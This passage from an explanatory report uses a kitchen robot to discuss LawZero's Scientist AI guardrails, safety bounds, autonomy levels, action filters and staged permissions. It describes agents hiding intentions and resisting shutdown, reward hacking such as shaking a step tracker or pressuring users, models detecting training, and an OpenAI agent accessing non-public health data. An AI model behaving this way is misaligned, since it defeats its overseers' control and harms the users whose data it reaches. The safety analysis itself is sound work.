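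Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. If the Predictor has the required symmetry, it can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 must have a mirror image towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find the property hard to test.

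The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats an answer as an intervention, in the "do" sense described earlier, and estimates what would happen if the system gave it. Suppose a cook turns the heat down more when the forecast chance of a spill is higher, so that hearing a forecast of q makes the true chance 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 50% is the only one that stays correct after the cook hears it, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

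Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. If a system forecasts that a shop will run out of eggs, customers may rush to buy them, while a forecast of plenty may keep everyone calm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design, the software around the Predictor chooses among such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call this software the *Scaffold* and require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

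### Withholding dangerous answers

The Scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event H if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. It withholds the answer if

logit P(H | answer) − logit P(H | no answer) ≥ α

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the log-odds, and α is a limit set by the designers.

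In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That's reasonable for a question about toxins, but not for a gas alarm, where failing to warn of a leak is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

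### The safety bound

Even with a harmless training target, training might produce a flawed Predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern that lets a dangerous plan past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. They prove that at every step of training

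P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly initialised Predictors were sorted into groups with similar training scores, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous Predictors. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

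The proof is short because it assumes that the limit C exists. The difficult question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

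Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't require independence. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000. R might therefore be vastly larger. They accept that such a misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other evidence. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training does not favor dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

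The argument also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm, and that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a whole series of answers. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee the latter, since many small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, adversarial questions, agents built around the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact. They also have only a partial solution for knowledge that the Predictor holds but can't express in words.

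### What still has to come from the world

A Scientist AI would avoid trial and error in the world during training. This weakens the claim that an AI needs autonomy to get data by acting, at least for abilities that consist of prediction, such as warning about spills or judging a robot's plan. A Scientist AI would help less with picking up a wet plate, because the probability that a statement is true doesn't specify how a gripper should move. Another system would still have to learn the movement.

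The design does little to reduce the need for recording. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy depends on the dataset revealing more about the true causes as it grows, and ordinary recordings may not do that, however many are collected. Contextualization could also make privacy harder to protect, because it attaches a source, place and time to each claim. These details help the system judge a cooking website, but in a recording of a family kitchen they would preserve who said what and when, information that a careful developer would want to delete.

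People would also have to run the experiments, which may limit progress more than computing power does. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check an idea almost at once, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik wants scientists to choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, an arrangement that would also suit kitchens.

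### When the results become training data

Suppose the Predictor suggests covering some pots on low heat, a person does so, and developers train the next Predictor on the results. The first system's answers have influenced its successor's training, which looks like the kind of feedback the design is supposed to exclude.

The 2026 paper allows this under certain conditions. Each training run must use a dataset fixed in advance. Results that arrive later may be added to the dataset for a later run, where they count as ordinary observations. Developers may not update the current Predictor on the effects of its own answers, or use those effects to decide which Predictor to keep. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor through live interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure to influence the world.

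The distinction makes sense for a single round, because the new Predictor improves its score by explaining what happened to the pots and gets no credit for having arranged the experiment. But the safety bound covers only one training run, and over ten rounds an early Predictor could shape most of the evidence that later ones learn from. If its theories leave out steam, it may never suggest an experiment that involves steam. Even without a hidden goal, this would make the data less neutral than the argument assumes.

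Developers could also reintroduce feedback by accident. A team might train three Predictors correctly, then keep the one whose experiments led to the most exciting discoveries. That would select for consequences even though each training run followed the rules. The network that suggests experiments carries a similar risk. In the 2025 design, it learns from information gains calculated inside the model. If developers rewarded it for real discoveries instead, its reward would depend on how the experiments turned out. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. For example, a system that predicts kitchen spills could become more accurate by keeping people from cooking.

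A developer who wants to use a Predictor's suggestions could keep the feedback weak as follows:

1. Finish training the Predictor before asking it for experiments, and don't update it while they are running.
2. Have people choose from the suggestions, and add some experiments that the Predictor didn't suggest, including a few picked at random.
3. Keep every result, including the boring ones, with a note of who chose the experiment and why.
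4. Train the next Predictor on the enlarged dataset, and choose between versions using tests written beforehand.

This would be much slower than the continuous learning that Silver and Sutton want. It would also give people time to examine each experiment before it takes place.

### One loop away from an agent

Anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, following its answer and reporting the result. The V-JEPA 2 robot arm, with its predictive model inside a planning program, worked much like this. Bengio and colleagues described this kind of loop in their 2025 paper and acknowledged that it could make a Scientist AI dangerous.

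LawZero's reply depends on the distinction it draws in *Goals Without Authors* between explicit and implicit agency. Agency is explicit when somebody has wrapped a system in a loop, and implicit when the system has picked up goals that nobody specified. People can read an explicit loop's code, see its purpose and put a guardrail between each proposal and the action. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness, and other software would compare these estimates with fixed limits. Lu and Bengio still want restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring around the agent.

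The reply is convincing when the goal is written in code that people can read. It is weaker when the plans come from another AI system that nobody fully trusts, an arrangement the 2026 design also allows. Safety then depends on whether the guardrail detects a harmful plan, and the bound doesn't cover agents of this kind. LawZero is also researching extensions that can take actions, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

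### Can it compete?

Critics also doubt that a passive system can keep up with one that acts. A scientist who can run experiments usually learns faster than one who only reads, so a company that lets its AI explore may overtake one that doesn't. Researchers have proposed question-answering "oracles" for years, but agents offer more obvious ways to make money.

LawZero replies that the whole system can still search databases and run programs while the Predictor itself stays passive. Bengio and colleagues also argue that contextualized data contain everything in the original text, so a good Predictor should in principle do what a language model does, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown this in practice. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished method. They would also train the Predictor from scratch, to avoid the human goals that an existing language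 model may have absorbed. All this work would be expensive for LawZero, which started with $40 million.

A guardrail may be a more realistic first product, because it doesn't have to do an agent's job better than the agent. But according to the 2025 paper, it must be at least as capable as the system it checks. In the short term, LawZero's researchers plan to fine-tune existing language models as guardrails, which would be quicker but would lack the stronger guarantees of the full design.

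### Hazards that the data leave out

For a kitchen robot, the most worrying objection is that a finite dataset may not contain the relevant danger. The safety bound measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which depends on the data and the prior. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to that posterior without making the posterior more accurate. If nothing in the data indicates that throwing water on burning oil spreads the fire, a guardrail that accurately reports the posterior might still approve a robot's plan to do so.

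Bengio and colleagues accept that their theorems don't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise every relevant hazard. They recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. They also assume that causal laws stay the same over time, so the Predictor might infer the danger of burning oil from physics without any record of a kitchen fire.

This helps only if at least one of the theories under consideration includes the hazard. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and concludes that finding them all is never guaranteed. A developer would still need to stage dangerous events on a test bench and limit what the robot can do when the guardrail is wrong.

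### Evidence so far

The case for Scientist AI still rests on argument. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work on the system was under way and that they were testing its components at increasing scales. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on ordinary language models, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance, called dropout, is also a training technique, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to be careful with ordinary models, but the experiment doesn't show that a Scientist AI would work.

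The 2026 paper proposes more direct tests. Researchers could ask a Predictor both whether a claim is true and whether somebody made it, then check that the answers differ in the right way and stay the same when they reword or translate the questions. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide useful early evidence. A developer could try this with the wooden spoon by training two copies of a small model on the same recipes, one in the original wording and one in contextualized form, with the same false claim about the spoon repeated a hundred times in each set. If the model trained on the contextualized recipes became as confident in the claim as the other model, the rewriting would have failed.

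## Letting a system act in the real world within limits

Neither a predictor nor a simulator can fully replace practice with real plates, and a robot that practises will drop some of them. Developers can decide how much freedom the robot has while it learns, from none to full freedom inside a closed room.

### Does more freedom mean more risk?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels by how much the model controls and how much its programmers have fixed in advance. The last column applies their levels to a kitchen robot.

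| Level | What the model controls | A kitchen robot at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing that affects what the program does next | Describes the dirty plates on a screen |
| Router | Which programmed path to follow | Starts either a washing routine or a waiting routine |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including its settings | Sets the force for a gripping routine |
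| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, in what order, and when to stop | Tidies the whole kitchen with ready-made skills |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including writing and running new code | Writes a new skill for handling knives and uses it |

The HomeBody robot, which fetched medicine using a library of ready-made skills, was at about the fourth level. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk at each higher level because they give up more control. At the third level, an inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool. At the fourth, one mistake can lead to a series of others. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out the fifth level because a system that can write and run any code might override the people in charge of it.

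The claim that harm grows with autonomy is based on a review of research, product descriptions, case studies and news reports. The review gives good reasons to expect this, but it doesn't measure how fast harm grows. The paper's autonomy scale also leaves out what the system can reach. A router that can turn on a gas stove could do more damage than a fully autonomous agent on a computer with no network connection, so a developer has to limit both autonomy and reach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a health research task accessed non-public data on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

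Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience can also make a system safer. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when a part breaks or when people seem distressed, while a fixed program would carry on as before. Developers can also correct a bad reward as they go. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up everything else, signs of human concern could change its reward before it went too far. Real experiments also take time, which may slow any self-improvement by AI. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials.

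Robots can reduce that delay by practising in parallel. In one experiment described below, 16 robots collected about 60 hours of practice in four hours. Correcting a system through experience also requires something to go wrong first, which is acceptable if the result is a chipped plate but not if it is a fire.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become very powerful, but thinks Silver and Sutton's plan for the reward would fail. A fitness assistant rewarded for the steps on a user's tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for good feedback from the user could pressure the user into giving it. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the mixture of measurements in response to feedback, but this doesn't help if an agent can exploit every available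 mixture.

The usual approach is to train an agent, watch it and fix what goes wrong. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. The agent could then hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Byrnes also thinks it is a bad plan to rely on restraining such an agent, because the developers would be competing with an increasingly capable opponent.

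This objection is serious for Silver and Sutton's long-term programme but weaker for a robot that washes plates. Washing plates doesn't require long-term planning, so the developers can end each attempt, and the reward for it, when the plate reaches the rack. The robot then gains nothing from longer plans. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might reduce the danger, but points out that they sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

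### Operators who take over

Under teleoperation, the robot has no autonomy because an operator chooses every movement. But a skilled operator loading a dish rack rarely lets a plate slip, so recordings of the work rarely show how to recover. A policy trained on them may make a small mistake, reach a position that appears in none of the recordings, and then make a bigger mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011. A policy that makes mistakes on a fraction ε of steps in situations like those in the demonstrations can have an expected total of up to about εT² mistakes over an attempt of T steps. If an expert also shows what to do in the situations the policy itself gets into, the expected total falls to about εT, provided the robot can recover from its mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it falls from up to 10 mistakes per attempt to about 0.1.

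A developer can get such data by letting the robot try the task while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. The operator has to be able to react before the robot does any harm. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre in the second it may take somebody to notice a problem, so the robot should move slowly at first. In a home, the operator may also see the family (discussed in "When supervising the system means watching people").

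Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combined such corrections with the robot's own practice. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots. After training a model on demonstrations, they repeated three steps:

1. Run the policy on the task, with an operator taking over in some attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
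2. Train a second network to look at the scene and estimate how many steps remain before the task is finished.
3. Use those estimates to label each action as good or bad, then train the policy on all the actions together with their labels. In use, the policy receives the label "good" as an input, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label.

The labels come from a quantity called the *advantage*. Each step earns a reward of −1, so a robot with 50 steps to go has an estimated value of −50. If ten steps later it has only 35 to go, then

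advantage = −10 + (−35) − (−50) = 5

The robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so those actions were better than expected, with an advantage of +5. If it still had 45 steps to go, it would have made only five steps' worth of progress, and the advantage would be −5. The researchers labelled all human corrections as good without calculating their advantage.

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Attempts with a human takeover | Result |
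|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | Over 90% success, with 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | None | 97% success |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 960 | 360 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, with twice as many successes per hour |

The 97% is for a single orange T-shirt that always started in the same position, so it doesn't mean the robot could fold any shirt that reliably. On box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and, in another test, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

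The robots improved at both laundry tasks without any corrections. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. Operators interrupt the robot when they take over, they correct it in different ways, and they can't easily teach it small improvements such as speed. People still had to judge every attempt and put the objects back.

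Those judgements also determine how careful the robot becomes, because the reward favours finishing quickly and penalises only what people count as failure. In the espresso test, the robot succeeded only if it made no critical mistake, such as dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee. If a developer forgot to count cracked plates as failures, a robot could learn to work quickly even when doing so cracked plates.

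*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The robots practised for four hours, with operators taking over when they thought it necessary. The policy's average score reached 0.95. Four of the tasks were long, lasting three to five minutes each, and their scores include partial credit, with half marks for a step that needed a second try. On these tasks the policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.79 for one trained on a fixed set of past records that included failures. The difference between 0.79 and 0.91 is the best estimate here of what a few hours of new practice can add.

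### Blocking unsafe movements

An operator can't watch every robot all the time. An *action filter* is a separate program that checks each command before the motors receive it and replaces unsafe commands. If the policy outputs the action a, the filter looks for the closest action b that is safe in the current situation s:

minimise ‖b − a‖² subject to b ∈ S(s)

Here S(s) is the set of actions that the developer's rules allow in that situation. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

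For example, a robot arm should be able to stop before it touches somebody's hand. If the hand is at distance d, the arm moves at speed v, the system takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow the arm at a rate r, then the rule is

vt + v² / (2r) ≤ d

With d = 0.25 metres, t = 0.1 seconds and r = 2 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 0.82 metres per second. If the policy's command is 1.2 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.82. This rule assumes the hand stays still, so a real filter would also have to allow for the hand moving towards the arm.

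The filter can enforce this rule only if the sensors detect the hand. Like the predictor's guardrail, it can also miss hazards that nobody has specified. Stopping isn't always safe either. For example, a robot carrying a pan of boiling water needs somewhere to put it down.

If the filter always stops the robot's arm in time during training, the policy may never learn to slow down near people, and it could be more dangerous than before if somebody later removed the filter. The developer can avoid this by recording both the original command and the one the robot carried out, giving a small penalty for each blocked command, and keeping the filter on after training. If the number of blocked commands rises after an update, the policy has changed in a way that the success rate may not show.

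Similar limits work for software agents. A developer can give an agent an account that can read certain files but not change them, and a network connection that reaches only listed websites. The account and the network should enforce these restrictions, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stay away from a site.

### Laboratories with a fixed list of actions

Automated laboratories take this approach further. The AI system can request only operations the machines support, such as dispensing a liquid or heating a tray, so nobody has to foresee every unsafe movement a free-moving arm could make.

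In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran the tests. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous best. People still handled the ingredients and improved the procedures. The team tested only one protein, but the experiment shows that a system can get a lot of data from its own experiments with very little freedom over how it acts.

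Dispensing and heating are harmless with some ingredients and dangerous with others, so the developer has to restrict the laboratory's ingredients as well as its operations.

A fixed list also doesn't prevent the system from misreading its results. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, which mixes and heats powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was a new material. Somebody independent has to check the measurements, as with the drone experiments.

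This method works less well in kitchens because saucepans, unlike laboratory trays, don't come in standard sizes. A developer could still use it for the more predictable parts of kitchen work. For example, a robot might choose only the temperature and length of a dishwasher cycle, and learn which settings get baked-on cheese off the plates.

### Free practice in a closed room

A robot can have much more freedom in a place where its mistakes do little harm. A kitchen robot, for example, could work in a locked mock kitchen with a power switch outside the door and no gas supply. Somebody must be able to reset the room after each attempt. The robot also shouldn't have internet access, since a locked door wouldn't stop it from placing an order or sending a message.

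The largest recent experiment of this kind is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which up to 96 robots practised the same task. Experts first taught them with demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the objects.

The method uses failures to choose which parts of successful attempts to emphasize in training. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. The ten or so best matches, each with an extra second before and after, become more likely to appear in training. The shared policy therefore gets more successful examples of the situation where the robot went wrong, and it never learns to imitate the failed movements.

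On a multi-stage phone-packing task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across all five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of 120 trials each, on two robots that had not collected training data. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same length of time. These results suggest that developers can replace much of the work of expert operators with simple judgements of success, at least for tasks that experts have already taught the robots to do fairly well.

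It also shows why such practice belongs in a controlled space. At the starting success rate of 79.2%, about one attempt in five failed. In the 96-robot run, a technical fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The resulting downtime was just 1.3% of the robots' total time, but a household with a robot running nonstop would have to deal with a stall about every day and a half, possibly while the robot was holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

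### A limit on the average can allow a disaster

Researchers use the term *safe exploration* for methods that keep a system from doing serious damage while it learns by trial and error. A common approach gives the system a cost to limit as well as a reward to increase:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward, C is the total cost of any damage, E means the average over many attempts, and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept.

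Suppose a broken plate costs 1 and a kitchen fire costs 1,000, and d is 0.1 per evening. Two very different policies satisfy the limit:

| Policy | Broken plates | Fires | Average cost per evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | One evening in 10 | None | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Dangerous | None | One evening in 10,000 | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 |

If the dangerous policy washes slightly more plates, the training will favour it. In 10,000 homes, it would start about one fire every evening.

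The developer could raise the cost of a fire, but any finite cost still allows some fires. It is better to set a separate limit on the probability of a fire, or to limit the average cost of the worst evenings. Over the worst 1% of evenings, the clumsy policy has an average cost of 1 and the dangerous one has an average cost of 0.0001 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 10, so a limit of 2 would exclude the dangerous one.

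All of these limits depend on knowing how often fires happen. The dangerous policy would have about a 90% chance of starting no fires in 1,000 evenings of practice, in which case it would look safer than the clumsy one. The limit also applies to the policy that comes out of training, and a system that learns how harmful fires are by trial and error has to start some. For severe harms, it is safer to remove the means, by disconnecting the gas or keeping oil out of the room, than to rely on the robot to learn how bad they are.

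### What a clean record proves

The earlier figure of 300 clean trials to rule out one dropped plate in a hundred comes from a general rule. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

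(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one robot at a minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours, or three weeks without a break |

A fleet of 96 robots could complete 30,000 one-minute trials in a little over five hours. But if one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. Current robot experiments are much smaller. The phone-packing policy failed in 2 of its 120 test trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Even 120 trials without a failure would have ruled out only rates above 2.5%.

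The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's working conditions. Suppose that on one evening in 100 something happens that the trials left out, such as a child reaching into the sink, and the robot fails on one in ten of those evenings. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many trials it passed without a child in the room.

Repeating trials in the same few places has a similar weakness. A developer could collect 30,000 trials by having a robot wash 600 plates in each of 50 homes. If the robot didn't fail in any of them, the same rule applied to homes gives a bound of 3/50, so up to 6% of all homes might still have an unusual sink or floor that makes it fail. Washing more plates in the same 50 homes would not lower that bound.

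After an update, a robot's earlier trials no longer measure the policy it is running. The new policy may be better on average but worse in a rare situation, and a small change to a neural network can cause a large change in what the robot does. This is a problem for robots that learn continuously. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps, so nobody could combine their practice runs as evidence about a single policy.

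A developer can keep one copy of the policy learning in the closed room while the homes use a fixed version that has passed its tests. The developer can also put as much of the safety as possible into parts that don't change. If engineers have tested a speed limiter with thousands of deliberately bad commands, most of that evidence remains valid when the developer installs a new policy, because the tests never depended on the policy behaving well. A new arm or camera would still require new tests.

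### Widening permissions

A useful permission is narrow enough to test. For example, "The robot may move plastic plates from the sink to the rack, at up to 0.25 metres per second, with nobody else in the room" specifies the task, the objects, the speed and the surroundings, while "The robot may help in the kitchen" is too vague. Everything else stays forbidden until the developer permits it.

For a plate-washing robot, the stages might look like this, with the action filter on from the second stage onwards:

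| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Wash plastic plates on a test bench, with an operator choosing every movement | The policy works in simulation, and the filter blocks deliberately bad commands on the bench |
| Corrections | Wash plastic plates on the bench, with an operator ready to take over | 300 attempts in a row without a takeover or a dropped plate |
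| Closed room | Practise freely with china plates in a mock kitchen, with nobody inside | 3,000 attempts by one fixed version without a breakage |
| Supervised home use | Wash plates in volunteers' homes, with an operator watching and nobody else in the kitchen | 30,000 attempts across many homes without an event that could have injured somebody |
| Unsupervised home use | Wash plates while adults are at home | Regular checks for as long as the robot is in use |

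The developer should write down the required evidence before the trials start. Otherwise, if a robot breaks a plate on its 201st attempt, the developer may be tempted to accept the 200 clean attempts before it as enough. Each new permission should change only one important thing where possible. If a robot gets sharper knives and less supervision in the same week, nobody will know which change caused an accident. In the table, both the plates and the room change between the second and third stages, which breaks this rule, but mistakes in an empty mock kitchen do little harm.

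Before the robot acts on a new permission, it can output its intended movements while a person does the job. The developer can check these for dangerous commands without the robot carrying them out. This won't reveal the mistakes that build up once the robot is in control, so it can supplement the supervised trials but not replace them. Some permissions also need approval from a public authority (see "Approving and checking a whole programme").

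### Withdrawing permissions

Developers should decide how to take a permission away before they grant it:

1. Set the triggers in advance. An injury, a fire or a disabled safety limit should immediately stop every robot that runs the same version. Smaller problems need a threshold. If operators normally take over in 2% of attempts, they should do so about 4 times in 200. Ten or more takeovers would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so that number should send the robot back a stage.
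2. Let anyone in the room stop the robot. Fleet-wide decisions should go to a named person who doesn't lose a bonus when the robots stand idle.
3. Enforce the withdrawal outside the learned policy, through the motor controller, the account or the power supply. The policy should have no way to change these.
4. Practise stopping. The robot needs a safe way to finish if it is holding hot water or broken glass, and the fleet needs a way to stop robots that have lost their connection. A permission that expires every day unless the developer renews it will lapse even if the stop command never arrives.
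5. Go back to the last version and permission with adequate evidence. An older policy isn't automatically safe if the household has since bought a new stove.
6. Find the cause, then start counting again. If the developer retrains the policy after a failure, the new version needs its own 3,000 or 30,000 clean attempts, and the situation that caused the failure should be among the tests.

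## When supervising the system means watching people

An operator who watches a robot in a kitchen for mistakes also sees the people there. Most limits on autonomy involve some observation like this, because a person or program has to notice that a robot is about to do harm before stopping it. A developer can reduce this observation by letting the robot work alone, but loses some protection against accidents.

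### Who can see through a home robot

The Norwegian-American company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, for $20,000 or $499 a month. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X says that when the robot doesn't know a complex chore, a 1X employee called an Expert "can remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times". Supervising can include controlling the robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, people operated it remotely for every task, according to Fortune (2026). BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operators work at the company's California headquarters and can see and hear through the robot.

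Owners have some control over this. They schedule the sessions, and Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app for setting permitted hours, closing off parts of the home and blurring faces. But the article also reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," said Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes an FAQ in which 1X promises not to sell the data or build profiles of owners, and says they can opt out of helping to improve NEO. The two accounts can both be true if owners can refuse to let 1X train on the video but must still let an operator see it, so buyers should ask about each permission separately.

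They should also ask how long 1X keeps the video. The company's *Privacy Policy* of October 2025 covers its website, payments and job applications. It doesn't mention video from robots or set a fixed retention period for anything. Before the planned launch in late 2026, the news site OODA Loop reported that 1X had not specified which chores would need human help, so buyers could not predict how often an operator would be watching.

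Weave Robotics exposes less of the home. Its Isaac 0 folds laundry from a fixed base, and a remote specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds when a fold goes wrong. According to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, the specialist sees diagnostic information and the feeds from the robot's head and wrist, and Weave collects no sound. The robot can fold T-shirts by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, so the operators still see some of the most personal items in the wash.

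Other companies avoid using remote operators in customers' homes. *Sunday predeployment data strategy*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that The Bot Company rejects them on privacy grounds and relies on data from robots working by themselves. This keeps strangers from looking into the home but leaves no trained person able to step in. Sunday, a competitor, pays people to do chores in special gloves and a camera hat before any robot enters a customer's home. Much of the recording is then of people who knew about it when they took the job, though a robot trained this way can still get stuck beside a customer's child. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that the head of Zeroth, another robot maker, thinks teleoperation in homes will be necessary for safety.

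The person watching may also be someone the household knows. 1X lets owners control NEO from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset, so an owner could use it to check on a partner, a teenager or a cleaner. The cleaner didn't accept any contract with 1X. Lights around NEO's ears signal its status, but they won't help a visitor who doesn't know what they mean. By the definition used here, regularly recording that visitor could be surveillance even if the owner agreed to it.

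### Eight hundred hours a day

Suppose 10,000 robots are each active for 8 hours a day and need an operator 1% of the time:

10,000 × 8 × 0.01 = 800 hours

Strangers would see 800 hours of video from homes every day, which in 26 days would add up to about as much as the whole EgoScale collection. That is less than five minutes a day per household, but the number of people who look in may matter more than how long they watch.

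If each correction takes 10 seconds, 800 hours is 288,000 corrections a day, or about 29 per home. A hundred operators working eight-hour shifts could just handle them. If each request goes to a randomly chosen operator, about 87 of the hundred will have seen inside a particular home within a week. The company could give each home a team of four, but those four would get to know the family's habits very well. Operators may also need to see what happened just before the robot got stuck. Adding 20 seconds of earlier video to each correction would triple the total to 2,400 hours.

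The 1% is probably optimistic for robots that do many kinds of chores. Token Runner cites a September 2026 test by the robot maker Figure in which its robots succeeded 56% of the time in 30 unfamiliar homes, counting any attempt that needed a person to step in for safety as a failure. One scheduled hour a day in each home would come to 10,000 hours. People may also appear more often in the video an operator watches than in the rest, because robots are more likely to need help when something unusual happens, such as a child grabbing the laundry. To detect those moments, software has to monitor the other 79,200 hours as well.

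### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Software agents create the same conflict without a camera. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that society needs to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examine three ways of finding out. The table's last column applies each one to an agent that orders a family's groceries and medicine.

| Measure | How it works | What it could do for the family's agent |
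|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A label on the agent's actions, sometimes linked to a card listing its developer, user and permissions | Tell a pharmacy that an agent placed the order, and possibly for whom |
| Real-time monitoring | Software checks actions as they happen and can block them | Stop an order for 500 boxes of painkillers |
| Activity log | A record of selected inputs and outputs, for later investigation | Show who asked for which medicine, and when |

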